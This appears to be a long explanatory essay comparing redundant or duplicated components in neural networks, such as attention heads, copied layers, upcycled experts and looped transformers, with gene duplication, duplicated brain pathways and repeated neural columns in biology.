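With ordinary backpropagation and the Adam optimiser, the layer effectively used about 154 of its 256 neurons. The researchers then repeated the training with the same data and initial weights, but rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the layer received a gradient of the same length. The effective number of neurons rose to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Both networks used the same rotation-based algorithm. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, the effective number was 332 with ordinary training and 2,046 with rescaled gradients. It depended strongly on the training method but varied little between seeds.

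When the ordinary network first fitted its training data, nearly all of its neurons contributed equally by this measure. Many then faded before the network began to generalise, because their gradients were too small to offset weight decay. The initial weights may influence which neurons fade, but Sager and colleagues show that they don't determine how many remain. The count includes neurons with different frequencies and phases, so it measures how widely computation is spread across a layer, not how many exact copies the layer contains.

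### Attention heads across seeds

Language models are much harder to analyse this way, so researchers mostly compare finished models. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained about 1,200 models across 26 architectures. They used 50 seeds for each of the 24 architectures with two, four or eight layers, and five seeds for each of two versions of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small.

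The researchers gave the models the same prompts and recorded where each head attended. They compared head i in one model with every head j in the same layer of another model n, and kept the best match. Averaged over the other N − 1 models, this gives the head's stability:

Sᵢ = 1/(N − 1) · Σₙ maxⱼ sim(i, j),

where sim is the average cosine similarity between the two heads' attention patterns. A value of 1 means that every other model has a head with an identical pattern.

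Heads in the early and late layers were generally stable, while those in the middle were not. In an eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The dip was larger in deeper models. When the researchers allowed matches from any layer, most came from the same layer, but matches for middle-layer heads were often in a neighbouring one. Similar heads may therefore form at slightly different depths under different seeds.

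Early and late heads are also the most alike within a layer, which can raise their stability scores. If all eight heads in a layer attended in the same way, each would have a perfect match in every other model, and the layer would score 1.0 whatever the initial weights. High stability can therefore reflect copies within a layer, and it doesn't show that any particular head learns the same role each time. In late layers, idle heads that mostly attend to the start of the text could also raise the score. Finding a match is a stricter test in the middle layers, where heads differ more.

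Weight decay reduced the differences between seeds. Replacing Adam with AdamW, a version with separate weight decay, made the 8- and 12-layer models and all the models without MLPs substantially more stable. Shallower models with MLPs improved only a little. The switch usually had almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. Bali and colleagues suggest that AdamW helps by limiting weight growth, since layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. Weight decay may also gradually erase what remains of the initial weights, although they did not test this.

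The residual stream was more stable than the heads, so different sets of heads can apparently combine to produce similar information. But the researchers measured similarity differently for the stream, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret. They found that unstable heads mattered more to the model's predictions in later layers, but the correlations were small and noisy.

These comparisons don't isolate the initial weights, because a seed can also change the order of the training data. Attention patterns also don't show what a head writes to the residual stream. But the study includes 50 models of one architecture, which is enough to run the test suggested earlier and measure how much the number of induction heads varies between seeds.

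### The same algorithm in different heads

A head can lose its role even within one training run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models across 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, which predicts the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role late in training, as head 11.0 became better at it.

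The model's performance on the tasks did not fall when these heads changed. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may play a part, but they leave the exact mechanism open. A replacement that grows stronger just as the old head fades could also mean that the model already had a weaker copy.

The researchers divided the indirect-object circuit into three steps to test whether the algorithm had changed too. In the last step, the name movers and copy-suppression heads determine which name the model outputs, with the copy-suppression heads lowering the repeated name's score. At each checkpoint, they measured how much of each step's effect came from the expected types of head, regardless of which individual heads had those roles at the time. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles.

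The algorithm was also similar in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, though the 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads. Larger models tended to keep the same components for longer and had more components in their circuits. The extra components could be copies, or they could each do a smaller part of the task. All the models belong to one family, and the tasks are simple. Harder tasks with more possible solutions might give different results.

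This turnover makes it harder to predict a head's role from its initial weights. Head 4.6, for example, was a name mover after 10 billion training tokens but not after 300 billion, so the accuracy of a prediction about its role would depend on when it was checked.

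## Copies made on purpose by growing and looping networks

When heads can change roles during training, it is hard to tell afterwards where a copy came from. But in some networks, engineers copied trained parts deliberately, usually to save training time. These copies start out identical at a known moment, so researchers can check whether further training keeps them alike.

### Widening a layer

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) described how to widen a trained network without changing the function it computes. The method gives each new neuron the input weights of a randomly chosen existing neuron, then divides the existing neuron's output weights equally between it and its copies. This is the equal-share case of the split from the embedding principle. For example, if a neuron with an output weight of 6 gains one copy, both end up with an output weight of 3.

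Copies of a neuron that start with equal shares of its outgoing weights stay identical during training, so the extra copies would contribute nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to every copy except the original. The noise is unnecessary when training already treats the copies differently, as dropout does by switching them off at different times.

Very little noise is enough to separate the copies if separating them lowers the loss. The difference between them then grows exponentially, as it did between attention heads, so starting at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 only doubles the time it takes to reach 1. If the loss is lower when the copies stay together, the difference shrinks and they merge again.

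Chen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with an Inception network that had about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers. After they widened it to the standard size, it learned faster than a network widened with random neurons and reached the same final accuracy as a full-size network trained from scratch. Many of the copies had presumably diverged by then, since identical copies would have left the network with no more capacity than the narrow one, but accuracy is only indirect evidence of this.

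### Stacking trained layers

Engineers can also copy whole layers to make a network deeper. In *Efficient Training of BERT by Progressively Stacking*, Gong, He and colleagues (2019) did this with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They trained a 3-layer model for 50,000 steps, put a copy of all three layers on top, and trained the 6-layer model for 70,000 steps. They then doubled it again and trained the 12-layer model for 280,000 steps. Training took 338 hours in total, compared with 441 for a 12-layer model trained from scratch, and the two models reached a similar loss.

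These copies can diverge without added noise because layers at different depths receive different inputs and error signals. Gong and colleagues compared the attention patterns of six heads on one sentence. Just after stacking doubled the model from 6 to 12 layers, the copied heads still attended much as the originals had. After another 70,000 steps, some heads had regained functions that stacking had disrupted, while others had developed new patterns. The sample is too small to show which outcome is more common.

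Gong and colleagues also tried adding upper layers that initially contributed nothing, which preserves the network's function exactly. These layers did not develop useful attention patterns in the same training time, and the loss stayed higher than with copied layers. Copied layers were a better starting point even though they change the network's function at first.

*Speeding up Deep Model Training by Sharing Weights and Then Unsharing* (2021) trains BERT with the same weights in every layer at first, then lets the layers differ. While the layers share weights, each update combines the gradients from every depth, so training favors weights that are useful throughout the network. Once the sharing ends, each layer follows its own gradient. The method needed fewer training steps and produced a better model, which suggests that much of the computation is common to layers at different depths.

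### Experts that start as copies

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in some layers with several MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. To build one cheaply, engineers can start every expert as a copy of the MLP from an ordinary trained model, a technique known as upcycling. If pᵢ(x) is the router's weight for expert Eᵢ, the layer's output is

y(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), with Σᵢ pᵢ(x) = 1.

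When all the experts equal E, the output is E(x) whichever ones the router selects, so at first the prediction loss gives the router no gradient. The experts have to diverge before the router can learn to choose between them. *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) explains that they diverge because each one trains on different tokens. In its experiments, models with randomly initialised experts took a long time to catch up with models whose experts were copies.

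Over longer training, the copies become a disadvantage. In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) trained models with eight experts, two of them active for each token, on 500 billion tokens. Plain copies started well but then improved more slowly than experts trained from scratch. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to a lack of specialisation. *OLMoE* (2024) suggests a related reason, which is that the copied weights may already suit the original model so well that training explores little beyond them.

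To fix this, Nakamura and colleagues replace the weights of a random fraction r of each expert's hidden neurons with random values of similar size. Two active experts then share about (1 − r)² of the original neurons, or a quarter if r is 0.5. These models kept the head start and improved about as fast as models trained from scratch. But making the experts different is not enough by itself. When the researchers built experts from models trained separately on Japanese, English and code, progress was again slow.

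*Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (Cao, Wang and Aletras, 2026) compared several ways of initialising the experts when adapting a model to new subjects. In Llama-3.1-8B, models whose experts began as plain copies averaged 51.0% on biomedical tests after training on legal and biomedical data. Two ways of randomising part of each copy gave 49.4% and 50.1%, so random differences didn't help here. The training was much shorter than in Nakamura and colleagues' runs, so the differences may not have had time to matter.

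Cao and colleagues did better by starting with identical experts and updating each one only on its own subject, which raised the biomedical average to 68.4%. But their method also froze most of the model, which protected its existing knowledge. The original model scored 66.2%, so most of the advantage over plain copies came from avoiding damage. How much specialisation itself contributed is largely unclear from this test.

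Routing can also help make experts less alike. *Router Upcycling* (2025) uses several routers instead of one, which lowered the similarity between experts' outputs by about 4% in two of the deeper layers.

### Repeated computation in grown and looped models

A looped model runs the same layers several times, so its repeated layers can never diverge. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared looped models with depth-grown ones, which engineers build by repeatedly duplicating layers in the middle of the network. After duplication, a grown model's layers can change independently. All the models in the main comparison had 24 layers' worth of computation and trained on about 400 billion tokens.

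At the end of training, the share that attention contributed to the residual stream followed a four-layer cycle in both the grown and looped models. Four layers was also the size of the duplicated or looped block. Both models relied more on their late layers than an ordinary model did. A looped model has to repeat itself to some extent because its weights are shared, but in a grown model nothing except the way it was built favours a four-layer cycle. Copies at different depths can therefore still show their common origin after long training.

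The grown models may benefit from this structure. On simple reasoning tests, such as copying words or tracking the value of a variable, the best one scored 48.0% and the ordinary model 34.6%, although their losses on held-out text were the same. A looped model with only 12 distinct layers scored 39.9%, despite a higher loss. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar trade-off. A 12-layer block run twice scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3 for 24 separate layers, but its perplexity was worse, at 7.90 compared with 7.40. Repetition seems to help with calculations that take several similar steps, while separate weights leave more room for other knowledge.

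### Running finished layers twice

Kapl and colleagues also reran a block of four middle layers in finished models, without further training. On one word-copying test, this as much as doubled the accuracy of the grown models but rarely helped the ordinary model. The first extra pass improved accuracy the most, a second usually brought it to its highest level, and further passes often lowered it.

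*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) reports that running blocks of three to five layers twice can improve ordinary models too. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, repeating three layers starting at layer 2 raised a reasoning score from 29.4% to 70.6%, but repeating five layers from the same point lowered it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, repeating three layers near the start improved mathematics performance by 5.6%, while repeating three near the end lowered it by 33.1%.

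The largest gain is weak evidence because Panuganti picked the best of 12 blocks and the test was probably small. The reasoning scores are all multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests that it had only 17 questions. On a broader test of 250 questions, four models with up to 3 billion parameters gained between 0.4 and 10 percentage points, but Mistral lost 5.6 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 1.6. If the two runs of each model were independent, the standard error of a difference would be up to about 4.5 points, so only TinyLlama's ten-point gain is clearly larger than chance would explain. Comparing the two runs question by question would detect smaller differences.

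Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, used a much harsher intervention. They ran only the first step of a model's computation, then either stopped or repeated that step until the model had run its usual number of steps. In a looped model, stopping early raised the loss by 1.43 nats, and repeating the step undid almost half of that increase. In two ordinary transformers, repeating a layer this way made predictions worse than stopping early did.

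Panuganti's models still run every original layer, with a few extra passes, whereas in the test by Dau and colleagues one repeated layer replaces all the later ones. Errors can also build up with each pass. If a block multiplies a small disturbance by 1.2 on each pass, the disturbance grows more than fourfold after eight passes. With a factor of 0.8, it shrinks to about a sixth. Among the five configurations that Dau and colleagues tested, only Huginn, a looped model trained with varying numbers of passes, shrank disturbances. Both ordinary transformers amplified them.

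The block's position probably also matters. Some late layers change the residual stream far more than others, so running them twice can push it well outside the range the final output step received in training. Training can reduce such problems. When Kapl and colleagues repeated a middle block during the last phase of training, even the ordinary model improved, from 10.6% to 12.6% on a set of school mathematics problems.

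### Repeats that depend on their neighbours

A layer that runs twice with the same weights can compute something different each time. In *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Accordion, a 24-layer mixture-of-experts model that can run up to 12 of its middle layers twice in a row. In the first six of these layers, the experts' combined output was about the same size on both passes but pointed in nearly unrelated directions. In layer 9, an average of only 1.5 of the eight experts selected on the first pass were selected again on the second. The residual stream had barely changed direction between passes, so a small change in input was enough to produce these differences.

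The researchers then removed second passes one at a time and in groups of three, leaving the first passes in place. The numbers below are the resulting increases in loss, in thousandths of a nat per token.

| Layers that lose their second pass | Sum of the three single costs | Cost of removing all three | Joint cost as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 | 33% |
| 10, 11, 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 | 18% |
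| 13, 14, 15 | 8.00 | 1.23 | 15% |
| 16, 17, 18 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 7, 11, 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 | 101% |
| 8, 12, 16 | 15.27 | 15.81 | 103% |
| 9, 13, 17 | 12.15 | 12.19 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 18 | 9.56 | 9.13 | 96% |

If the repeats in adjacent layers were spare copies, removing them together would instead do more harm than the total from removing each alone. This happens with the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 Small, so single ablations understate the value of the backups. In Accordion, removing one repeat does more harm when its neighbours' repeats remain, so single ablations overstate the value of these repeats.

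One possible reason is that neighbouring layers adjust to each other. At four of the repeated layers, the second pass's output partly opposed what the next layer added on its first pass, much like the corrections between layers that Patrawala and colleagues found in ordinary models. Removing one repeat would then leave the next layer correcting for output that is no longer there. Zhang and colleagues caution that their measurements don't establish this. The adjacent and spaced groups also contain different layers, so distance may not be the cause. Layers 9 and 10 are neighbours, yet removing both repeats did 97% as much damage as the two separate removals added together, compared with 47% for layers 10 and 11.

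### Implications for unplanned copies

Deliberate copies within a layer fit the explanation from shared training dynamics. Identical neurons stay identical until something separates them, and copied experts seem to specialise slowly even though they train on different tokens. This helps explain why unplanned copies last, but not how they form, because neurons with random initial weights have to become alike first.

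Ordinary training never copies weights from one layer to another, so it has no counterpart to gene duplication across layers. Yet Gong and colleagues chose to stack layers because they had seen similar attention patterns in the upper and lower layers of a BERT model trained from scratch. Most of those heads attended to nearby tokens or to the first token, simple patterns that heads could easily learn more than once. Induction heads in distant layers may also have been learned separately, although they rely on the same earlier heads. If such heads were copied from a common block, other parts of the network should repeat at the same spacing, as they do in grown models.

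## How biologists tell inherited copies from convergent ones

A genome, like a trained network, contains many parts that do similar jobs. Some are inherited copies, which arise when an error duplicates a stretch of DNA and later generations inherit both copies. Others are convergent, meaning that unrelated genes independently evolved to do the same job. Biologists can often tell the two apart because gene sequences change slowly. Two genes with a common ancestor usually still have similar sequences, even after their jobs have changed, whereas unrelated genes rarely match over a long stretch.

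### Families of gene circuits

Conant and Wagner (2003), in *Convergent evolution of gene circuits*, applied this test to whole circuits in yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. Some genes regulate the activity of others, and the same small patterns of regulation appear many times in one genome. In a bi-fan, two genes each regulate the same two target genes. Yeast has 542 bi-fans. Evolution could have produced them by duplicating a few ancestral bi-fans, or unrelated genes could have repeatedly evolved the same connections.

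Conant and Wagner counted two circuits as related only if the genes at every corresponding position had similar sequences, and they grouped related circuits into families. If n circuits form C families, the index of common ancestry is

A = 1 − C/n.

If no two circuits are related, C equals n and A is 0. If they all belong to one family, A is 1 − 1/n, which is close to 1 when n is large. The yeast bi-fans formed 435 families, so

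A = 1 − 435/542 ≈ 0.197.

Some of this relatedness could be accidental, because yeast has so many duplicate genes that bi-fans with separate origins can contain matching ones. Conant and Wagner used a permutation test to estimate how much relatedness chance would produce. The average was 0.135, and a value as high as 0.197 would occur by chance 18% of the time.

| Organism | Circuit type | Circuits | Families | A | Average A by chance |
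|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | Bi-fan | 542 | 435 | 0.197 | 0.135 |
| Yeast | Feed-forward loop | 48 | 44 | 0.082 | 0.023 |
| Yeast | Two-regulator module | 176 | 168 | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| Yeast | Regulatory chain (size 3) | 33 | 33 | 0 | – |
| *E. coli* | Bi-fan | 27 | 27 | 0 | – |
| *E. coli* | Feed-forward loop | 11 | 11 | 0 | – |

The only sign of common ancestry was in yeast's feed-forward loops, in which one regulator controls a second and both control a third gene. Five of the 48 loops formed one family, which was marginally significant (P = 0.05). The other 43 did not group with any other loop. The family disappeared when Conant and Wagner used their strictest threshold for what counts as a real regulatory connection.

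The test is likely to miss some duplication, especially in larger circuits. If each gene in a duplicated four-gene circuit has an 80% chance of keeping its place, all four keep their places only 41% of the time, and the index counts the rest as unrelated. A second test avoids this problem because it uses single genes. If evolution had often duplicated whole circuits, a regulator would be more likely to belong to a bi-fan when one of its duplicates did. In yeast, 80% of regulators with such a duplicate belonged to a bi-fan, compared with 82% of regulators in general. In *E. coli*, the figures were 67% and 50%, but with only 22 regulators that difference could easily be due to chance.

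Bi-fans also overlap, so the number of families doesn't equal the number of times evolution produced the pattern. Two regulators that share three targets form three bi-fans. If they gain a fourth shared target, three more bi-fans appear at once.

Teichmann and Babu (2004), in *Gene regulatory network growth by duplication*, studied individual connections in the same two organisms. They concluded that genes had inherited more than a third of the known connections from a duplicated ancestor and gained about half as the duplicates diverged. They also concluded that the networks had grown gradually, not by duplication of whole circuits. This fits Conant and Wagner's result, because duplication can supply a circuit's genes, and even some of its connections, without producing the whole circuit.

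Conant and Wagner go further and argue that repeated independent origins make a strong case for optimal design. This claim is less secure because, as they point out, regulators recognise short DNA sequences, so new connections arise easily. A pattern could therefore recur partly because it is easy to make. Similarly, universality across trained networks shows that a solution is easy to reach, but not that it is the best one.

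### What happens after a gene duplicates

In *Evolution by Gene Duplication* (1970), Susumu Ohno argued that genomes lose most duplicate genes. While one copy does the original job, harmful mutations can accumulate in the other until it stops working. Occasionally a copy acquires a useful new function before that happens, and natural selection then preserves both.

Far more duplicates survive than this account predicts, as Force, Lynch and colleagues (1999) pointed out in *Preservation of Duplicate Genes by Complementary, Degenerative Mutations*. If disabling mutations occur at a rate u per gene copy in each generation, the probability that one copy has stopped working after t generations is about

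1 − e^(−2ut).

With u at one in a million, this is 86% after a million generations. About 72% of the pairs in maize have survived since its genome doubled about 11 million years ago. Maize has one generation a year, so at this rate hardly any should remain.

Force and colleagues proposed a third outcome, in which the copies divide the old job between them. Many genes have several control regions, each of which activates the gene in a different tissue. If one copy loses its control region for limbs and the other loses its control region for the brain, the animal needs both. Harmful mutations can therefore preserve duplicates, even if neither copy gains anything new. For a gene with two control regions, the probability of this outcome is

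P = [2r/(1 + 2r)] · [r/(1 + 2r)],

where r is how often mutations disable one control region, relative to the part that encodes the protein. The first factor is the chance that the first mutation disables a control region and not the whole gene. The second is the chance that the next one disables the other control region in the other copy. If r is 1, the copies divide the job 22% of the time. More control regions make it likelier, and with five of them r need only be 0.3 for a probability of 30%.

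A pair of zebrafish genes shows how biologists recognise that duplicates have divided the original gene's job. The gene *eng1* is active in the developing front fins, and its duplicate *eng1b* is active in certain neurons of the hindbrain and spinal cord. Mice and chickens, whose ancestors split from those of zebrafish before the duplication, have a single version that is active in both places. The ancestral gene therefore probably did both jobs, and each zebrafish copy lost one. The two copies also lie on different chromosomes, near corresponding members of another gene family, which suggests that a whole stretch of chromosome duplicated at once.

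In the vertebrate brain, duplicate genes seem to divide an old role more often than they gain a new one. In *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared the cell types in which duplicate genes are distinctively active in humans, mice, lizards and lampreys. They attributed about 78% of the changes to division and 21% to new roles. They acknowledge that their method may detect division more easily than new roles. It treats a role as ancestral if at least three of the four species have it, so a role that a copy gained before the species separated would look ancestral.

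Duplicated genes can also share some functions and differ in others. According to *Zebrafish* (2024), a review of the fish's duplicated genes, either *hoxb1a* or *hoxb1b* can promote the development of the neuron that triggers the fish's escape response, yet each gene also has functions of its own. *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes* (Krakauer and Nowak, 1999) explains that exact duplicates are hard to preserve because mutations can disable either copy without harm. But a redundant function can survive if the DNA behind it also supports a function that only that copy has. Most heads in GPT-2 Small also seem to have several roles, so training might keep a head's redundant role because removing it would disturb another role that only that head performs. Nobody seems to have tested this.

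### Duplicated structures in brains

Brain regions are harder to trace than genes. Nearly all of an animal's cells have the same genome, so biologists can't compare the gene sequences of two regions to find out whether one began as a copy of the other. Instead, they compare which genes are active in each region and how many such regions different species have.

The cerebellum sends its output through paired clusters of neurons called cerebellar nuclei. Amphibians and cartilaginous fishes such as sharks have one pair, reptiles and birds have two, and mammals have three. Kebschull, Richman and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar nuclei evolved by repeatedly duplicating a conserved cell-type set*, measured gene activity in 4,605 neurons from the mouse nuclei. The same three classes of inhibitory neuron appeared in every nucleus. The excitatory neurons formed 15 types, each found in only one nucleus,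 but these types fell into two classes, and every nucleus contained both. Chickens had the same five classes.

Kebschull and colleagues conclude that evolution repeatedly duplicated the whole set, and that mainly the excitatory neurons then diverged. In humans, the lateral nucleus has grown to 17 times the size of either of the other two, and one excitatory class has expanded at the expense of the other. The repeated set is good evidence for duplication, but less direct than a matching sequence. All the mouse nuclei get their neurons from the same two embryonic zones, which might supply the same classes to a region that arose without duplication. Kebschull's lab is now studying amphibians and lungfish to learn what the single ancestral nucleus was like, according to a *Conference Report* on cerebellar development.

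Genes and brain regions can duplicate at very different times. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 20 confirmed marker genes for the excitatory neurons came from whole-genome duplications that happened at least 150 million years before the extra nuclei appeared. The gene copies may have helped the nuclei diverge, but those duplications can't have directly created the nuclei.

Chakraborty and Jarvis (2015), in *Brain evolution by brain pathway duplication*, make a similar argument about birdsong. Parrots, songbirds and hummingbirds independently evolved the ability to learn sounds. In each group, the brain regions for song lie in or beside regions that control other movements. Chakraborty and Jarvis propose that the song pathway began as an extra copy of the movement pathway. On this account, song regions are inherited copies within each bird's brain but convergent across the three groups.

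If the proposal is right, most genes should be about as active in the song regions as in the movement pathway, but genes that guide connections should differ in activity. A comparison of roughly 3,000 to 7,000 genes found this pattern. The song regions resembled the neighbouring movement regions more than they resembled regions for hearing or touch. Some song regions are in different places in the three groups, which could count against the proposal, but *Molecular Mapping of Movement-Associated Areas in the Avian Brain* points out that the movement regions next to them differ in position too.

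Parrots may have a further copy. Their song regions have a core, which resembles the song regions of other song-learning birds, and a surrounding shell, which those birds lack. Chakraborty and Jarvis suggest that the shell is a partial copy of the core. However, the shell's gene activity is closer than the core's to that of the surrounding movement regions, so the shell could instead be a second copy of the movement pathway. They think this is less likely because the shell surrounds the core and connects mainly to it. They also consider whether song neurons migrated from elsewhere and came to resemble their new neighbours in some ways. Similarity between attention heads in one layer is hard to interpret for the same reason, since heads can become alike by sharing inputs and error signals.

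A small change during development can duplicate a brain structure. Adding extra copies of one gene to part of a mouse embryo's developing cortex produced a partial second copy of the area that processes touch, with its own input. In both mice and birds, though, the process that builds a region repeats, not its finished wiring. In this respect, brain regions are more like the heads of a layer than genes are, because the heads also develop from similar starting points under the same rule.

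### When a second circuit is worth keeping

Seoane (2020), in *Fate of Duplicated Neural Structures*, uses a simple cost-benefit model to ask when a brain should keep two copies of a circuit. Each circuit performs several tasks and fails at each with probability ε. Success at a task earns a benefit b, and the part responsible costs ĉ(1 − ε) to maintain, so reliable parts cost more. If both circuits perform the same task, coordinating them costs a further c. The net benefit per task is

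one circuit: (1 − ε)(b − ĉ)

two circuits: b(1 − ε²) − 2ĉ(1 − ε) − c.

The second circuit is therefore worth keeping if

c < (1 − ε)(bε − ĉ).

With b = 1, ĉ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, a second circuit is worthwhile only if the coordination penalty is less than 0.08. If the error rate is 0.1 or lower, a second circuit is never worthwhile, because there are too few failures for it to correct.

Duplication is more beneficial when the tasks form one complex function that works only if they all succeed. With five such tasks and the same error rate, one circuit succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and two succeed with probability 0.96⁵, or about 82%. Keeping the second circuit is now beneficial if the coordination cost is less than about 0.41 per task. If errors are so frequent that costs exceed benefits with either one circuit or two, the best option in the model is to have no circuit for the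 complex function.

In the model, the best choice is always two full circuits, one or none, never a partial backup. Combining separate tasks into one complex function can make a second circuit worth adding, but it can make one worth dropping only if the error rate or the cost of coordination also changes. Seoane concludes that the emergence of a complex function such as language can't by itself explain why that function came to rely mainly on one side of the brain.

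This model doesn't transfer easily to trained networks. It assumes that the two circuits fail independently, but identical heads reading the same input would fail together. GPT-2 Small also has the kind of partial backups that the model rules out. Like the other arguments from usefulness, the model explains why a copy might last but not how it arose.

### What could stand in for ancestry in a network

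In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah considered gene duplication as a model for why larger vision networks seem to have several specific detectors where a smaller network has one general detector. When a genome duplicates, one copy of each gene can keep the old role while the other changes. But Olah thought the analogy was weaker because gene duplication depends on a duplication event. Ordinary training has no such event, although deliberately copying layers or experts is one.

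Taken literally, Conant and Wagner's index would therefore be zero for every ordinary network, so it wouldn't distinguish heads that the same training signal had made similar from heads that had developed independently. Comparing the final weights wouldn't solve the problem, since training could give two heads similar weights simply because they do the same job.

The nearest substitutes for ancestry are similar initial weights and similar gradients early in training. The timing matters because once two heads do the same job, their gradients may be similar for that reason alone. With this change, researchers could apply the index to the induction heads of a language model:

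1. Train the model and save its weights and each head's gradients at frequent intervals.
2. Link two induction heads if they started out similar or received similar gradients before either could perform induction. For heads in different layers, compare how each responds to the same text, because their weights act on different versions of the residual stream.
3. Count the families of linked heads and calculate A.
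4. Replace the induction heads with random heads from the same layers, recalculate A, and repeat this many times to find out what chance would produce.

With five induction heads, A would be 0.2 if only two were linked and 0.8 if all five belonged to one family. Researchers would have to repeat this with many seeds, because one network would be too few. They could set the threshold for a link using models with a known history. Layers that engineers had copied should form families, while heads from separately trained networks should not.

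If A were well above chance, heads that became copies would have had more in common early in training than their layers alone can explain, which is what shared training dynamics would predict. A value near chance would fit separate discovery, but it could also mean that the training signal pushed every head in a layer equally. Biologists can't rerun evolution to separate these possibilities, but researchers could retrain the model from the same seed without one of the heads and see whether the others still form at the same time.

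Biologists compared zebrafish with mice and chickens to infer what the ancestral gene did. With a neural network, researchers can test a saved checkpoint to see directly what a head did earlier in training. In GPT-2 Small, head 5.1 responds mainly to long matches, while head 5.5 responds to both long and short ones. Retraining the model with frequent checkpoints could show how such a pair develops. If both heads respond to short matches at first and one later stops, they began as copies and then partly divided the job. If one never responds to short matches, they were probably never full copies.

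## Repeated modules in brains and how far the comparison holds

The brain regions in the previous section had at most a few copies each, but some brains repeat a small circuit hundreds of times. The clearest example is the fly's visual system. A fly's eye has about 800 small units, each with its own lens. According to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, a map of one fruit fly's brain, these units connect to columns of neurons in a hexagonal grid. The same grid repeats in the four main regions of the optic lobe, the part of the brain that processes vision.

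### Columns in the fly's optic lobe

Nern, Loesche and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, traced the neurons in one optic lobe of another fly and sorted about 53,000 of them into 732 types. Fifteen types have one neuron in nearly every column. Across 800 columns, these types account for about 12,000 neurons, or 23% of the total. Most of the neurons missing from this pattern would be in columns at the edge of the grid.

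The wiring repeats along with the neurons. Nern and colleagues grouped neurons by their connections alone, and every neuron of the 15 types fell into the correct group. This is stronger evidence of repetition than the usual test for induction heads, which measures only behaviour.

Each column does the same job for a different part of the visual field, so if one failed, its neighbours could not replace it. Two other types of neuron, Dm4 and Dm20, have 48 neurons each, but only the Dm20 neurons overlap enough to be possible spares. The Dm4 neurons divide the visual field between them without overlapping, while the Dm20 neurons are much larger and several of them cover each column.

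Some columns also differ from the rest. Along the upper rim of the eye, the light-sensitive cells detect polarised light and connect to specialised neurons.

### One programme for many columns

All of a fly's cells carry the same genes, and stem cells in its developing optic lobe go through the same sequence of gene activity, producing the same types of neuron many times. The fly doesn't learn each column separately. In this respect the columns are more like the positions in a convolutional network, which all use the same weights, than like attention heads that have separately learned induction.

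The resemblance extends to how the shared instructions change. If a network uses the weights w at every position p, the gradient is the sum over all the positions:

dL/dw = Σₚ ∂L/∂wₚ,

where L is the loss and wₚ stands for the weights as used at position p. Similarly, a mutation in a gene that helps to build columns can affect all 800 at once. If it improves each column's contribution to the fly's survival by 0.001 and the effects add up, the total benefit is 0.8. Two induction heads have no such link, because changing one head's weights leaves the other's as they were.

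A fly's genes largely determine which types of neuron a column contains and how they connect. The attention heads in a layer share a learning rule, but that rule doesn't specify what each head should do.

The comparison with a convolutional network is imperfect because a column's neurons can change individually after they form. The BERT model described earlier is a closer parallel because its layers shared weights at first and were later trained separately.

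### The cortical column

The evidence for repeated columns in the mammalian cortex is much weaker. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes how Vernon Mountcastle proposed them in the 1950s after recording from single neurons in the part of a cat's cortex that processes touch. When Mountcastle inserted an electrode at right angles to the surface, neurons at every depth responded to nearly the same spot on the body and the same kind of stimulus, such as pressure on the skin or rotation of a joint. When he inserted it at 45 degrees, the spot shifted gradually. Mountcastle concluded that the neurons formed vertical columns up to half a millimetre wide.

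In macaques, the kind of stimulus that neurons responded to changed about every half millimetre, but Mountcastle and the anatomist Tom Powell found no visible borders in the tissue at those points.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found a similar arrangement in the visual cortex, where neurons above and below one another respond most strongly to edges at the same angle. By the late 1970s, many researchers regarded the column as the basic unit of the whole cortex. Mountcastle's later review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), makes the more limited claim that columns within an area of the cortex share a basic design, while columns in different areas can differ in their cells, connections and way of processing.

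In 2005, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed 50 years of this research and concluded that the column may have no function. Much of their case rests on comparisons between animals, which Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, summarise:

- Rats and squirrels have neurons that respond strongly to edges at particular angles, but these neurons don't form columns.
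- Guinea pigs have barrels, the clusters of neurons that represent single whiskers in some rodents, but don't sweep their whiskers to explore. Cats have whiskers but no barrels.
- About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lack ocular dominance columns, which separate input from the two eyes. Others have them in only part of the visual cortex, yet their vision is intact.

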